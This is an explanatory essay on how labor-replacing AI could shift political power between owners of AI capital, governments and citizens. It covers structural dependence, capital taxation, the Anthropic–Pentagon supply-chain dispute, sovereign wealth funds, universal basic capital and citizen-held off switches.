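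Politicians can read only so many messages. When the American telecommunications regulator asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received over 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student on the other side had submitted 7.7 million. The regulator repealed the rules anyway. One student with simple software could nearly match an industry's volume of comments, but that volume had very little influence.

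If officials receive far more well-written arguments because of AI, they may rely more on people they already know and trust. Personal access could then become more valuable, and donors already get meetings more easily than other constituents do. Officials could instead use AI to read everything they receive and check whether real constituents sent it, which would help people without money or contacts. Voters could use AI to check what politicians and advertisers tell them, but how much this helps will depend partly on whether they can trust the AI's owner not to favor one side.

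## How governments come to depend on owners, and owners on governments

Owners of AI capital would have some influence even if they never hired a lobbyist or paid for an advertisement. Officials need growth, jobs and tax revenue, which in a market economy come largely from private investment, so they tend to avoid policies that would make owners stop investing. Political scientists call this structural dependence.

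Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (2020), a reprint of a 1977 essay by the sociologist Fred Block, argues that owners don't have to organize against radical reform, because officials already rely on business confidence. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar argument in 1982, comparing the market to a prison. A government can order people to pay taxes, but it can't normally order them to build factories or hire workers, so it has to offer them incentives. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) explains that no party doubles the minimum wage overnight, because it expects that businesses would dismiss workers or leave the country. Each business would only be protecting its own profits, but the government would suffer as much as if the businesses had coordinated.

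Some statistical evidence supports this. In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Swank found that governments in 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 tended to cut the tax burden on companies when business investment was low, and cut it more during economic crises. This is only an association, and the cuts may have happened because business-friendly parties won more elections in bad times.

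### A tax that doesn't deter investment

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to test whether governments are this constrained. They concluded that almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment, once the right taxes and transfers are in force. In a later paper, they discuss one suitable tax, which falls only on profits that owners don't reinvest.

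Suppose this tax is 50 percent and investments return 10 percent a year. An owner with $100 of profit can take it out now and spend $50 after tax. Or the owner can reinvest the whole $100 untaxed, take out $110 next year and spend $55. Reinvesting gives the owner 10 percent more to spend, as it would without the tax, so the owner has just as much reason to invest.

The result changes if owners expect the tax to rise. If it is 20 percent today and they expect 50 percent next year, they can spend $80 now or $55 later, so they take their money out. Once the rate is 50 percent and they expect it to stay there, investing pays again. The damage occurs while owners expect the increase but don't yet have to pay it. A government could avoid this by raising the tax without warning, but parties in a democracy usually campaign on their tax plans and then debate them in public.

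The later paper, Wallerstein and Przeworski's *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (1995), finds that the same condition matters when owners can invest abroad. Mobile capital makes profits harder to tax only if investors expect taxes to rise. Labor-replacing AI would make that expectation hard to avoid. In a country where millions of voters were losing their wages, owners could reasonably expect a higher tax after every election, whatever the current government promised.

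### What changes when AI does the work

AI would weaken one source of owners' influence, because a government that fears unemployment has less reason to please an investor whose machines employ hardly anyone. The government would instead depend on owners for revenue. Taxes on employment now bring in about two-thirds of American government revenue, and Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects them to bring in less just as more people need welfare payments. Governments would then have to strike a deal with AI companies to tax profits and capital more heavily, and in return the companies would gain a say in what the money pays for.

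Paying most of the taxes doesn't by itself let a company bargain over them, because taxes are compulsory. Oil companies stay in Norway despite a 78 percent tax on their profits because they can't take the oil fields with them. Carvalho's deal is therefore most likely where owners can credibly threaten to build their next data center elsewhere.

Trammell expects this threat to become much stronger when capital earns more. Suppose an owner has 100 units of capital in each of two countries. One country raises its tax, and the owner then puts all new investment into the other. If the owner reinvests all returns and no equipment wears out, the first country stays at 100 units. The second has 200 × (1 + r)^t − 100 units after t years, where r is the yearly return:

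| Time since the tax rise | Capital in the lower-tax country, at 5% returns | At 100% returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 110 | 300 |
| 4 years | 143 | 3,100 |
| 10 years | 226 | 204,700 |

The lower-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after just over eight years at 5 percent, or seven months at 100 percent. A government that raised the tax just after winning an election could probably defend the result four years later at 5 percent, but hardly at 100 percent. The higher-tax country still has its 100 units and can tax them, so it loses only growth. But if machines become obsolete quickly, as Trammell expects, it also loses existing capital unless somebody replaces it.

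With higher returns, a country would also forgo more capital during the waiting period in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model. If owners stopped reinvesting for a year while parliament debated a tax, the country would end up with about 5 percent less capital than otherwise if returns were 5 percent, and 50 percent less if returns were 100 percent.

A new factory today usually needs trained workers nearby. Trammell points out that robot factories could be built almost anywhere, including places where nobody lives and perhaps eventually international waters or space. Tax havens would become more powerful. Their economies are small now because few people live there, so larger countries can punish them with little harm to themselves. A haven that attracted most of the world's AI capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and could threaten them in return.

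A return of 100 percent a year is far higher than any whole economy has had, and data centers still need electricity and chips. A few countries control the supply of advanced chips, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. These governments could decide which havens can grow, as long as they agree with one another.

### Companies that could withhold AI

Moving investment takes months even in the faster of Trammell's two cases, but a company could withdraw an AI service in an afternoon. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes how AI companies might become able to threaten whole countries with this. He presents it as a worst case to guard against, and he assumes that leading AI will keep requiring huge investments and secret know-how, so only a few companies can supply it.

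Western governments want growth and fear falling behind China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, data and intellectual property. These governments also help pay for development, protect the models from theft and limit the number of competitors. Eventually the companies and the security agencies become so entangled that Carvalho calls them a single "AI complex". With cheap finance and light regulation, the complex buys up energy suppliers, chipmakers and firms that sell AI applications. Other firms can't easily go back after dismissing staff and reorganizing around AI, so the AI companies raise prices until they collect most of those firms' profits.

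At that point the companies could carry out what Carvalho calls the equivalent of a national strike, by denying a country the AI that does much of its work. They could also punish a single firm or person by supplying slightly worse AI, which the victim would find hard to prove. Carvalho thinks countries other than the United States would be more exposed, because American companies would supply much of their labor while recording the profits in tax havens.

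The strength of such a threat depends on the alternatives, as it does when factory workers strike. Suppose a country produces 100 units a day with the leading AI and 10 with none. If it has no substitute, it loses 90 units a day during a strike and might accept almost any demand. If it can switch within a week to an open-weight model that lets it produce 85, it loses 90 a day for up to a week and only 15 a day after that. The company would lose its sales there, and other countries would hurry to arrange their own substitutes.

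A few executives could order a strike by an AI company, while stopping a factory takes thousands of workers acting together. But if rival companies kept selling, customers would switch to them. A national strike therefore needs either a single supplier or several that cooperate, which is why Carvalho's assumption about competition matters.

Carvalho also considers a world where anyone could run AGI cheaply, so companies couldn't coerce a country by cutting it off. He thought this had become more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download. He still sees three ways for power to concentrate. Running the best AI might take more compute than most countries have, governments might restrict open models for security reasons, or the profits might go to a few platforms that sell applications built on cheap models. The third would give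 companies less power over a country than a monopoly on the models would. Open-weight models have since stayed fairly close behind the best private ones, so cutting off a country with enough chips to run them would probably do limited damage today.

### What owners need from governments

Owners depend on governments to enforce contracts, protect patents and keep other people out of their data centers. Besley and Persson argue in *The Origins of State Capacity* that a state's ability to support markets through law and its ability to collect taxes both depend on past investment, and that each typically makes the other more valuable. Owners who want reliable courts will therefore usually find them in states that are also good at taxing. Some small tax havens have excellent courts and low taxes, but many rely on larger countries for defense.

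Governments can also license companies, buy from them, restrict what they sell or take them over. As Carvalho notes, governments nationalized factories or directed their work during major wars, and Ford switched from making cars to making bombers in the Second World War. In peacetime, one protection against seizure is that skilled employees may leave or refuse to cooperate. Suppose a company earns 100 a year and pays 30 in tax. If the state seized it and earnings fell to 20 because the engineers quit, the state would be worse off. If AI ran the company and obeyed whoever controlled it, the state might collect 90. Governments would still be restrained by the fear of scaring off other investors, but owners would lose the protection they now get from their staff.

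### Who gave way

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was partly about the power to withdraw AI. The company's contracts barred using Claude to run weapons that kill without human control or to spy on Americans on a large scale. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require that AI companies allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which is based on a court opinion, Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and in early March the Pentagon declared its products a supply chain risk and ordered their removal within 180 days.

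Pentagon officials pointed out that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and that this made them doubt the software would keep working. Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch and suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

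An appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one on September 25, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use an old version forever. It accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives didn't matter under the law in question. A month earlier, a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under another law, calling it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. Anthropic asked the full Washington court in October to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit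 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

Neither side has given way. Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon could remove Claude but couldn't make the company change its terms. Each could hold out because the Pentagon had other suppliers and Anthropic had other customers. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, yet investors bought about $94 billion of its shares in November. If Anthropic had been the only company that could supply such AI, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms or take control of the company.

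The ruling may still influence Anthropic's competitors. The dissenting judge warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic now makes a similar argument, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. But the dispute concerned how the military may use AI, so it is weaker evidence about whether owners could protect their income from a heavy tax.

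Chinese founders had far less protection from the state. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, the Shanghai stock exchange halted the public offering of Ant Group, a payments company he controlled that had been about to raise some $34 billion. In 2021, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and the government banned companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit. Ma, whose majority of Ant's votes had protected him from other shareholders but not from the state, gave up control of the company in January 2023.

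The founders gave way because they had no independent courts or opposition party to turn to, and they couldn't move their Chinese customers abroad. But the government also softened its approach after economic growth slowed. Officials began promising to support private companies, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading founders, including Ma. The state could defeat any one owner but still wanted owners in general to invest, as Block and Lindblom would expect. It is hard to tell how much the crackdown reduced growth, because China also had strict pandemic controls and a property slump in those years.

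American towns have been able to refuse AI investment while giving up much less. In the local votes on data centers on November 3, 2026, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The companies probably lost partly because a finished data center employs few people, so a town that refuses one gives up some tax revenue but few permanent jobs.

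Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* uses Tesla's car plant in Grünheide, in the German state of Brandenburg, to illustrate what Lindblom called the privileged position of business. In February 2024, Grünheide's residents voted against expanding the plant. Three months later, the local council approved a smaller expansion anyway. The plant employed roughly 12,000 people, but the vote was also only advisory, which made it easier for the council to ignore.

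The data center votes covered a tiny part of a country with more than 3,000 counties, and they probably took place where opponents were already well organized. Companies can build elsewhere, and by making sites scarcer, the votes may even raise the value of data centers already running, some of which the same companies own. Voters who want to reduce owners' income, rather than keep a building out of their town, would need a state or national government to act.

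### If a government turned hostile

Owners could hold out against a government determined to take their AI capital only if the government had no other supplier of AI and couldn't run seized data centers itself. They would also have to stay united, even though each could gain by making a separate deal with the government.

To rely less on their home government, owners could keep enough of their capital abroad, in a country willing and able to defend it. They would then depend on that country's government, which could raise their taxes once they had nowhere better to go. Owners would be much safer if several strong countries competed to host them, but they might be no better off than before if only one or two countries could protect large data centers.

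Much would also depend on who commanded automated police and armies. Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some have fallen when soldiers refused. Trammell notes that a robotic army would obey its commander even without popular support. If that commander answered to an elected legislature and the courts, even extremely rich owners would have to obey the law. Neither owners nor other citizens could rely on their rights if a single leader had personal control. Carvalho expects AI surveillance to make revolt less likely too.

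Owners would be strongest if the company that supplied the robots could update or disable them without the government's consent. The company could then refuse to let the state use them to enforce a law against it. Pentagon officials removed Anthropic's Claude over a much smaller dependence, which suggests that governments would notice this danger. They could insist on holding the weights themselves, approving every update or buying from several suppliers. These precautions would be harder to take if the only good supplier had already become essential.

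Trammell thinks ordinary citizens could keep some power even if nobody needed their work, because people who can cause enough disruption can also demand a say. He suggests that a society could deliberately preserve this ability, much as people go to the gym now that their jobs no longer keep them fit. The right amount would be hard to set, since citizens would need to be disruptive enough that owners and officials couldn't ignore them, but not so much that one angry person could cause a catastrophe. Whoever controlled the automated police would also have a strong reason to take that ability away.

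## Whether citizens without wages can keep a claim on AI capital

Pessimists, whose argument Trammell describes in order to dispute it, expect people to lose their political power once their work loses its value. They argue that full automation would undo what industrial work did for democracy. They also expect voters living on state payments to keep asking for more, which would give owners more to lose from elections than they have now. They point out that democracy is young, since states have existed for about five thousand years and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries.

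Boix is less worried about rich countries. He counts 69 cases between 1800 and 2007 in which a democracy became a dictatorship. Half happened in countries with an income per person below $2,500, another third between $2,500 and $5,000, and none above $10,000. He also trusts elections to make politicians respond to hardship, and he cites research that found inequality doesn't endanger democracy in highly developed countries, supposedly because very rich people hardly notice higher taxes.

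This record is only partly reassuring, because it ends in 2007 and covers only countries that needed workers. V-Dem, a research project that rates the world's governments, later judged that Hungary had ceased to be a democracy, despite an income per person well above $10,000.

How much owners would mind the taxes depends on what voters ask for. Suppose a country's income is $80,000 per adult and the government pays every adult $20,000, which takes 25 percent of all income. If AI raises income to $800,000 per adult, the same payment takes only 2.5 percent, and owners may find it easier to pay than to fight. But if voters want to keep getting a quarter of the country's income, owners still lose 25 percent. If owners value each doubling of their wealth equally, as in Laine's reasoning, they would mind that loss as much as before. So owners are more likely to tolerate payments that prevent poverty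 than payments that keep up with growth.

Rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, such as pensioners. Pessimists can answer that pensions are a poor comparison, because most taxpayers expect to grow old, while few owners of AI capital expect to need a basic income. Payments to people disabled from birth are better evidence, though they cost much less. Trammell and Ho explain how such transfers could last even if only the rich paid for them. Each rich person's taxes help fund the legal system that makes the others pay, so nobody can easily stop paying alone. They admit that a shock or a new deal among the rich could end this arrangement.

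Trammell argues that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. High taxes can discourage people from working hard or founding companies, but this wouldn't matter if AI did both. People also tend to think that income from capital, especially inherited capital, is less deserved than pay. The incentive argument applies only once automation is nearly complete, since until then a heavy tax could still discourage founders and engineers whom the economy needs. Pessimists also doubt that democracy will last.

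The optimists' best reply is that people can have power without being useful if they can cause enough disruption, though nobody knows whether they could still do so against automated police. Voters would therefore be wise to secure a claim early, while they still earn wages and can strike, as the dockworkers did over automated cranes. A promise of future payments would be a weak claim because a later government could break it.

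### From gifts to off switches

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they give to citizens. At the bottom is philanthropy, in which owners simply choose to share. At the top is capital that citizens own and can physically switch off. The proposals would work roughly as follows:

| Proposal | Who votes the shares | What a hostile government or company could do | What happens if people sell |
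|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners or their foundations | Donors can stop giving | People have nothing to sell |
| Basic income | Private owners | A government can cut the payment, and companies can move taxable profits abroad | People could borrow against future payments, unless the law forbids it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The fund's managers | A government can spend the fund or keep its income, and a company can issue shares with extra votes to insiders | Only the fund can sell |
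| Universal basic capital | Citizens, or fund managers for them | A government can tax or seize the shares, and a company can dilute their votes | The buyer gets the income and the vote |
| Basic capital with off switches | Citizens | A government can ban the switches, and companies can build machines without them | The buyer gets the switch too |

A fund or a shareholding has one advantage over basic income, however generous either is. If a company moves abroad, its shareholders still get their dividends, but the government may not be able to tax it to fund a basic income.

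Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic public fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than shares held individually. If each of 270 million citizens owned a few shares, most would probably never vote them, while a fund could cast all the votes together.

People could also use a cash payment to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give some reasons why a state might still prefer to hand out capital. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone from domination by a few owners, and individuals may buy too few shares because much of that benefit goes to others. A large fund can also invest in private companies that small savers can't get into.

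### Public funds

Norway's fund mostly pays for public services. A spending rule normally limits the government to spending about 3 percent of the fund each year, or some $9,000 per citizen. The central bank manages the fund and votes its shares under rules set by elected politicians.

Alaska's fund, which also comes from oil, pays cash. It holds over $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill summary *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The state can take about 5 percent of the fund a year, which would be about $6,000 for each of its roughly 740,000 residents, but most of that pays for government. A formula set the dividend until 2016, when the governor halved it to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court later ruled that politicians could decide the amount each year. The payments continued, but citizens' ownership of the fund didn't give them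 a right to any particular share of its income.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would create a much larger fund. AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue would give the fund half of their stock as a one-time tax. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, partly in cash to citizens and partly for purposes such as health care and housing. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the fund's starting value at about $7 trillion.

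That estimate makes it possible to work out what a smaller stake would pay. If half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, 10 percent is worth $1.4 trillion. A payout of 5 percent a year comes to $70 billion, which is about $260 for each of some 270 million American adults. The payment rises with the value of the companies and the rate of return:

| Value of all the AI companies | Yearly payment per adult at 5% | At 20% |
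|---|---|---|
| $14 trillion | $260 | $1,040 |
| $140 trillion | $2,600 | $10,400 |

Even a fund that owned all the companies would pay only $2,600 at today's values and a 5 percent return. A public stake therefore can't replace wages yet, though it might if AI did most of the work and the companies collected most of the income. If the income went to their customers or to landowners instead, a fund that held only AI companies would miss it. The Decoder reports that the fund OpenAI proposes in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) would also invest in the broader economy, which would avoid this problem.

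If the companies lost half their value, the fund would too, and a 5 percent payout would fall by half. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any such losses and the federal government wouldn't, but this is true only in the sense that the government wouldn't have paid for the shares.

Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could have more than four. Citizens would therefore control the companies through the same politicians whom owners already try to influence. The fund might also have less voting power than its shareholding suggests. Half of Anthropic's Class A shares carry only about a quarter of its general vote, and the founders' extra votes come from a single share, which is hard to divide. The bill tries to address this by giving the government board seats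 and other governance rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

Making the government a large shareholder in AI companies could weaken both competition and regulation. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns that government representatives with one agenda, sitting on every AI company's board, could lead rivals to act together. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate them, but the ban would be hard to enforce. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute doubts that a government can regulate a company neutrally while owning part of it, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Suppose a safety rule would cut an AI company's value by $100 billion. A government with a 2 percent stake would lose $2 billion, and one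 with half would lose $50 billion. A larger stake therefore gives citizens more income but also gives their government more reason to avoid regulating the company.

DeHaven also points out that Norway and Alaska filled their funds with revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, while Sanders would take private property. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge this under the Constitution. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

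Some AI executives and officials prefer voluntary stakes. Sam Altman has suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to American public funds, according to a Financial Times report described in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). If every company in Sanders's estimate did so, the stakes would pay about $130 per adult a year at 5 percent. Axios's *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that President Trump has also discussed stakes. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder to insure them against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A company would also be better off giving up 5 percent if that let it avoid a 50 percent tax.

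The American government already owns parts of other companies. It has invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel and holds a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives it special governance rights, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026). The bank rescue of 2008 had a special inspector general, a congressional panel and regular audits, but the new stakes have no such supervision, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, called the stakes "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". The $27 billion comes to about $100 per adult, and no law entitles citizens to any of it.

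Other governments have invested in AI companies directly. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support domestic AI startups, and China has invested through state venture funds for more than a decade, often in return for a say in company decisions. The Congressional Research Service describes both mainly as industrial policy. Neither shows that a government would pass the profits on to its citizens.

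### Shares for every citizen

In his 2021 essay, Altman wanted citizens to receive shares themselves. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay a tax of 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. Every adult would get an equal part of both. He estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade, assuming that company and land values doubled. If a company issued no other shares and its original owners bought none back, the tax would halve their stake in about 27 years.

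The United States has since started giving some capital to children. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account, called a Trump Account, for each child born from 2025 to 2028. By law, the money goes into funds that track the American stock market, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). The computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife, Susan, promised $250 to each of another 25 million children. The U.S. Department of the Treasury also accepts large gifts of company stock for the accounts. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that Trump administration officials have discussed adding shares in AI companies.

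An investment of $1,000 in large American companies 18 years earlier had grown to about $6,000 by the start of 2026, according to Axios' *Trump accounts launch in 2026* (2026). Four percent of that would give an 18-year-old an income of $240 a year. If AI raised returns to 30 percent a year, the $1,000 would grow to about $112,000 over 18 years, so even small grants could matter a lot in a fast-growing economy.

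The accounts may still widen inequality, because families can add up to $5,000 a year per child. At the same past rate of growth, a child whose parents paid in the maximum every year would have about $245,000 at 18, some 40 times as much as a child with only the government's money would have. Fund managers would normally vote all the shares.

Broad ownership of capital doesn't last if most people sell their shares. In 1992, Russia began giving almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people had just lost their savings to inflation and sold their vouchers for a few dollars, often to managers and investors who were taking control of the companies. Voucher sales only partly explain why ownership became so concentrated, because many of the largest fortunes came from later deals between the government and a few bankers. But a family with no wages would be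 under at least as much pressure to sell its share of AI capital.

Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that people must be unable to sell or accumulate their basic capital. Boix makes a similar proposal, which he traces to Thomas Paine. Each person would get a fixed amount of capital at birth and, as an adult, could spend only the returns. He would introduce it only if AI created a permanently unemployed class. A ban on selling would last only as long as the government enforcing it. It would also prevent people from selling shares to pay for a $20,000 operation or because they disliked the company.

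Basic capital grows along with the economy's capital, but someone has to decide how fast a basic income rises. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for slow increases. If capital income grew by 20 percent a year and the basic income by 10 percent, after ten years the payment would be 42 percent of what it would have been if it had kept up. It would still have more than doubled, so many voters might not object.

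### Taxes that could pay for it

Trammell favors a progressive tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes, because it spreads ownership as well as income. He accepts that it would slow growth. In an economy where machines do everything, growth comes from saving income and using it to build more machines. If capital earns 10 percent a year and owners reinvest it all, it grows 17-fold in 30 years. If the government takes half of the return and gives it to people who spend it, capital grows only about fourfold. Investing the money in a public fund would avoid much of this loss, but citizens would have to wait for the income.

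A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, doesn't penalize saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend, but it leaves ownership concentrated. A progressive consumption tax could take more from the richest, though they might postpone their spending until a later government lowered the rate.

Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than other taxes on capital. Trammell cites research suggesting that around half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. He would tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps by giving every child a payment at birth. In the earlier example where the gap between the rich and everyone else grew 3.3-fold in a generation, a 70 percent inheritance tax on the rich would cancel the increase. In the example with very high returns, where the gap grew about 400-fold,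 the rate would have to be 99.75 percent. If medicine greatly lengthened rich people's lives, the government might wait centuries to collect anything.

Taxing land and minerals doesn't drive them abroad or reduce their supply. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, so a tax on them can't raise more than that unless their share grows. Some economists propose a "token tax" on the use of AI models. Growiec and colleagues think it could reduce inequality at first, but they expect most income to eventually go to the owners of chips and robots, and a tax on software would then raise very little.

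Any tax on capital works better if countries cooperate, since owners can otherwise invest elsewhere. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15 percent, but in 2025 the largest rich economies agreed to exempt American companies from important parts of it. Trammell has what he calls a tenuous hope that AI will make it easier to monitor such agreements and punish countries that break them.

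Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to make companies give shares to a national fund according to their sales in the country. If the rule were 10 percent of a company's shares multiplied by the country's part of its sales, a company with 5 percent of its sales in Chile would give Chile 0.5 percent of its shares. Moving a data center wouldn't change the amount. But poor countries buy little, and would buy even less if their people lost their wages, so they would receive few shares. Boix suggests that rich countries gradually open their borders, since migration may be the only way for people in poor countries to benefit. Voters in the rich countries might object to splitting their dividends among more people.

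### Something to withhold

Public funds and taxes leave citizens dependent on the government for income. Two other proposals would give people something that owners need, as owners once needed their labor. In one, Trammell and Ho's off switch, each citizen would own some valuable machines and could direct them, shut them down or even destroy them. A large group could then stop production, much as strikers do. Trammell and Ho present this as an extreme case and warn that a badly designed version would be extremely dangerous. A hacker who took over the switches could cut off a country's food or electricity.

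The switches could also quickly become less effective. Suppose citizens own half of all machines and can halve production by using their switches. If the total number of machines doubles every year and the new ones have no switches, the citizens' machines will be only about 6 percent of the total after three years. Citizens would need a law requiring switches on new machines and a way to stop a government from repealing it.

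The other proposal is collective bargaining over information. Vincent and colleagues note that information is almost free to copy, so competition drives its price toward zero. They want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to form organizations that can negotiate with AI companies for payment, limits on how the companies use the information, or reports on what they do with it.

Such an organization would have to keep AI companies from getting the same information elsewhere, for example by copying it from a website. It might also break antitrust law, which normally stops competing sellers from agreeing on a price. Vincent and colleagues therefore want governments to clarify or widen the exceptions. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have political influence. Open models don't solve the problem either if using them profitably takes a lot of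 capital.

The organization's bargaining power would depend on the alternatives, as workers' bargaining power does. Suppose its information would add $10 billion a year to an AI company's profit, but the company could earn $9 billion of that using free sources or AI-generated data. The company would then pay at most $1 billion a year for the information, or $100 for each of the organization's 10 million members.

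People also can't withhold what companies have already copied. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. But the settlement concerned pirated copies, and the judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was legal. Copyright law gave the authors much more leverage than refusing to write more books would have. New information about people themselves, such as how patients respond to a drug, may keep its value longer because AI can't collect it without them. But a drug company needs only so many patients, so most people couldn't rely on providing such information for a regular income.
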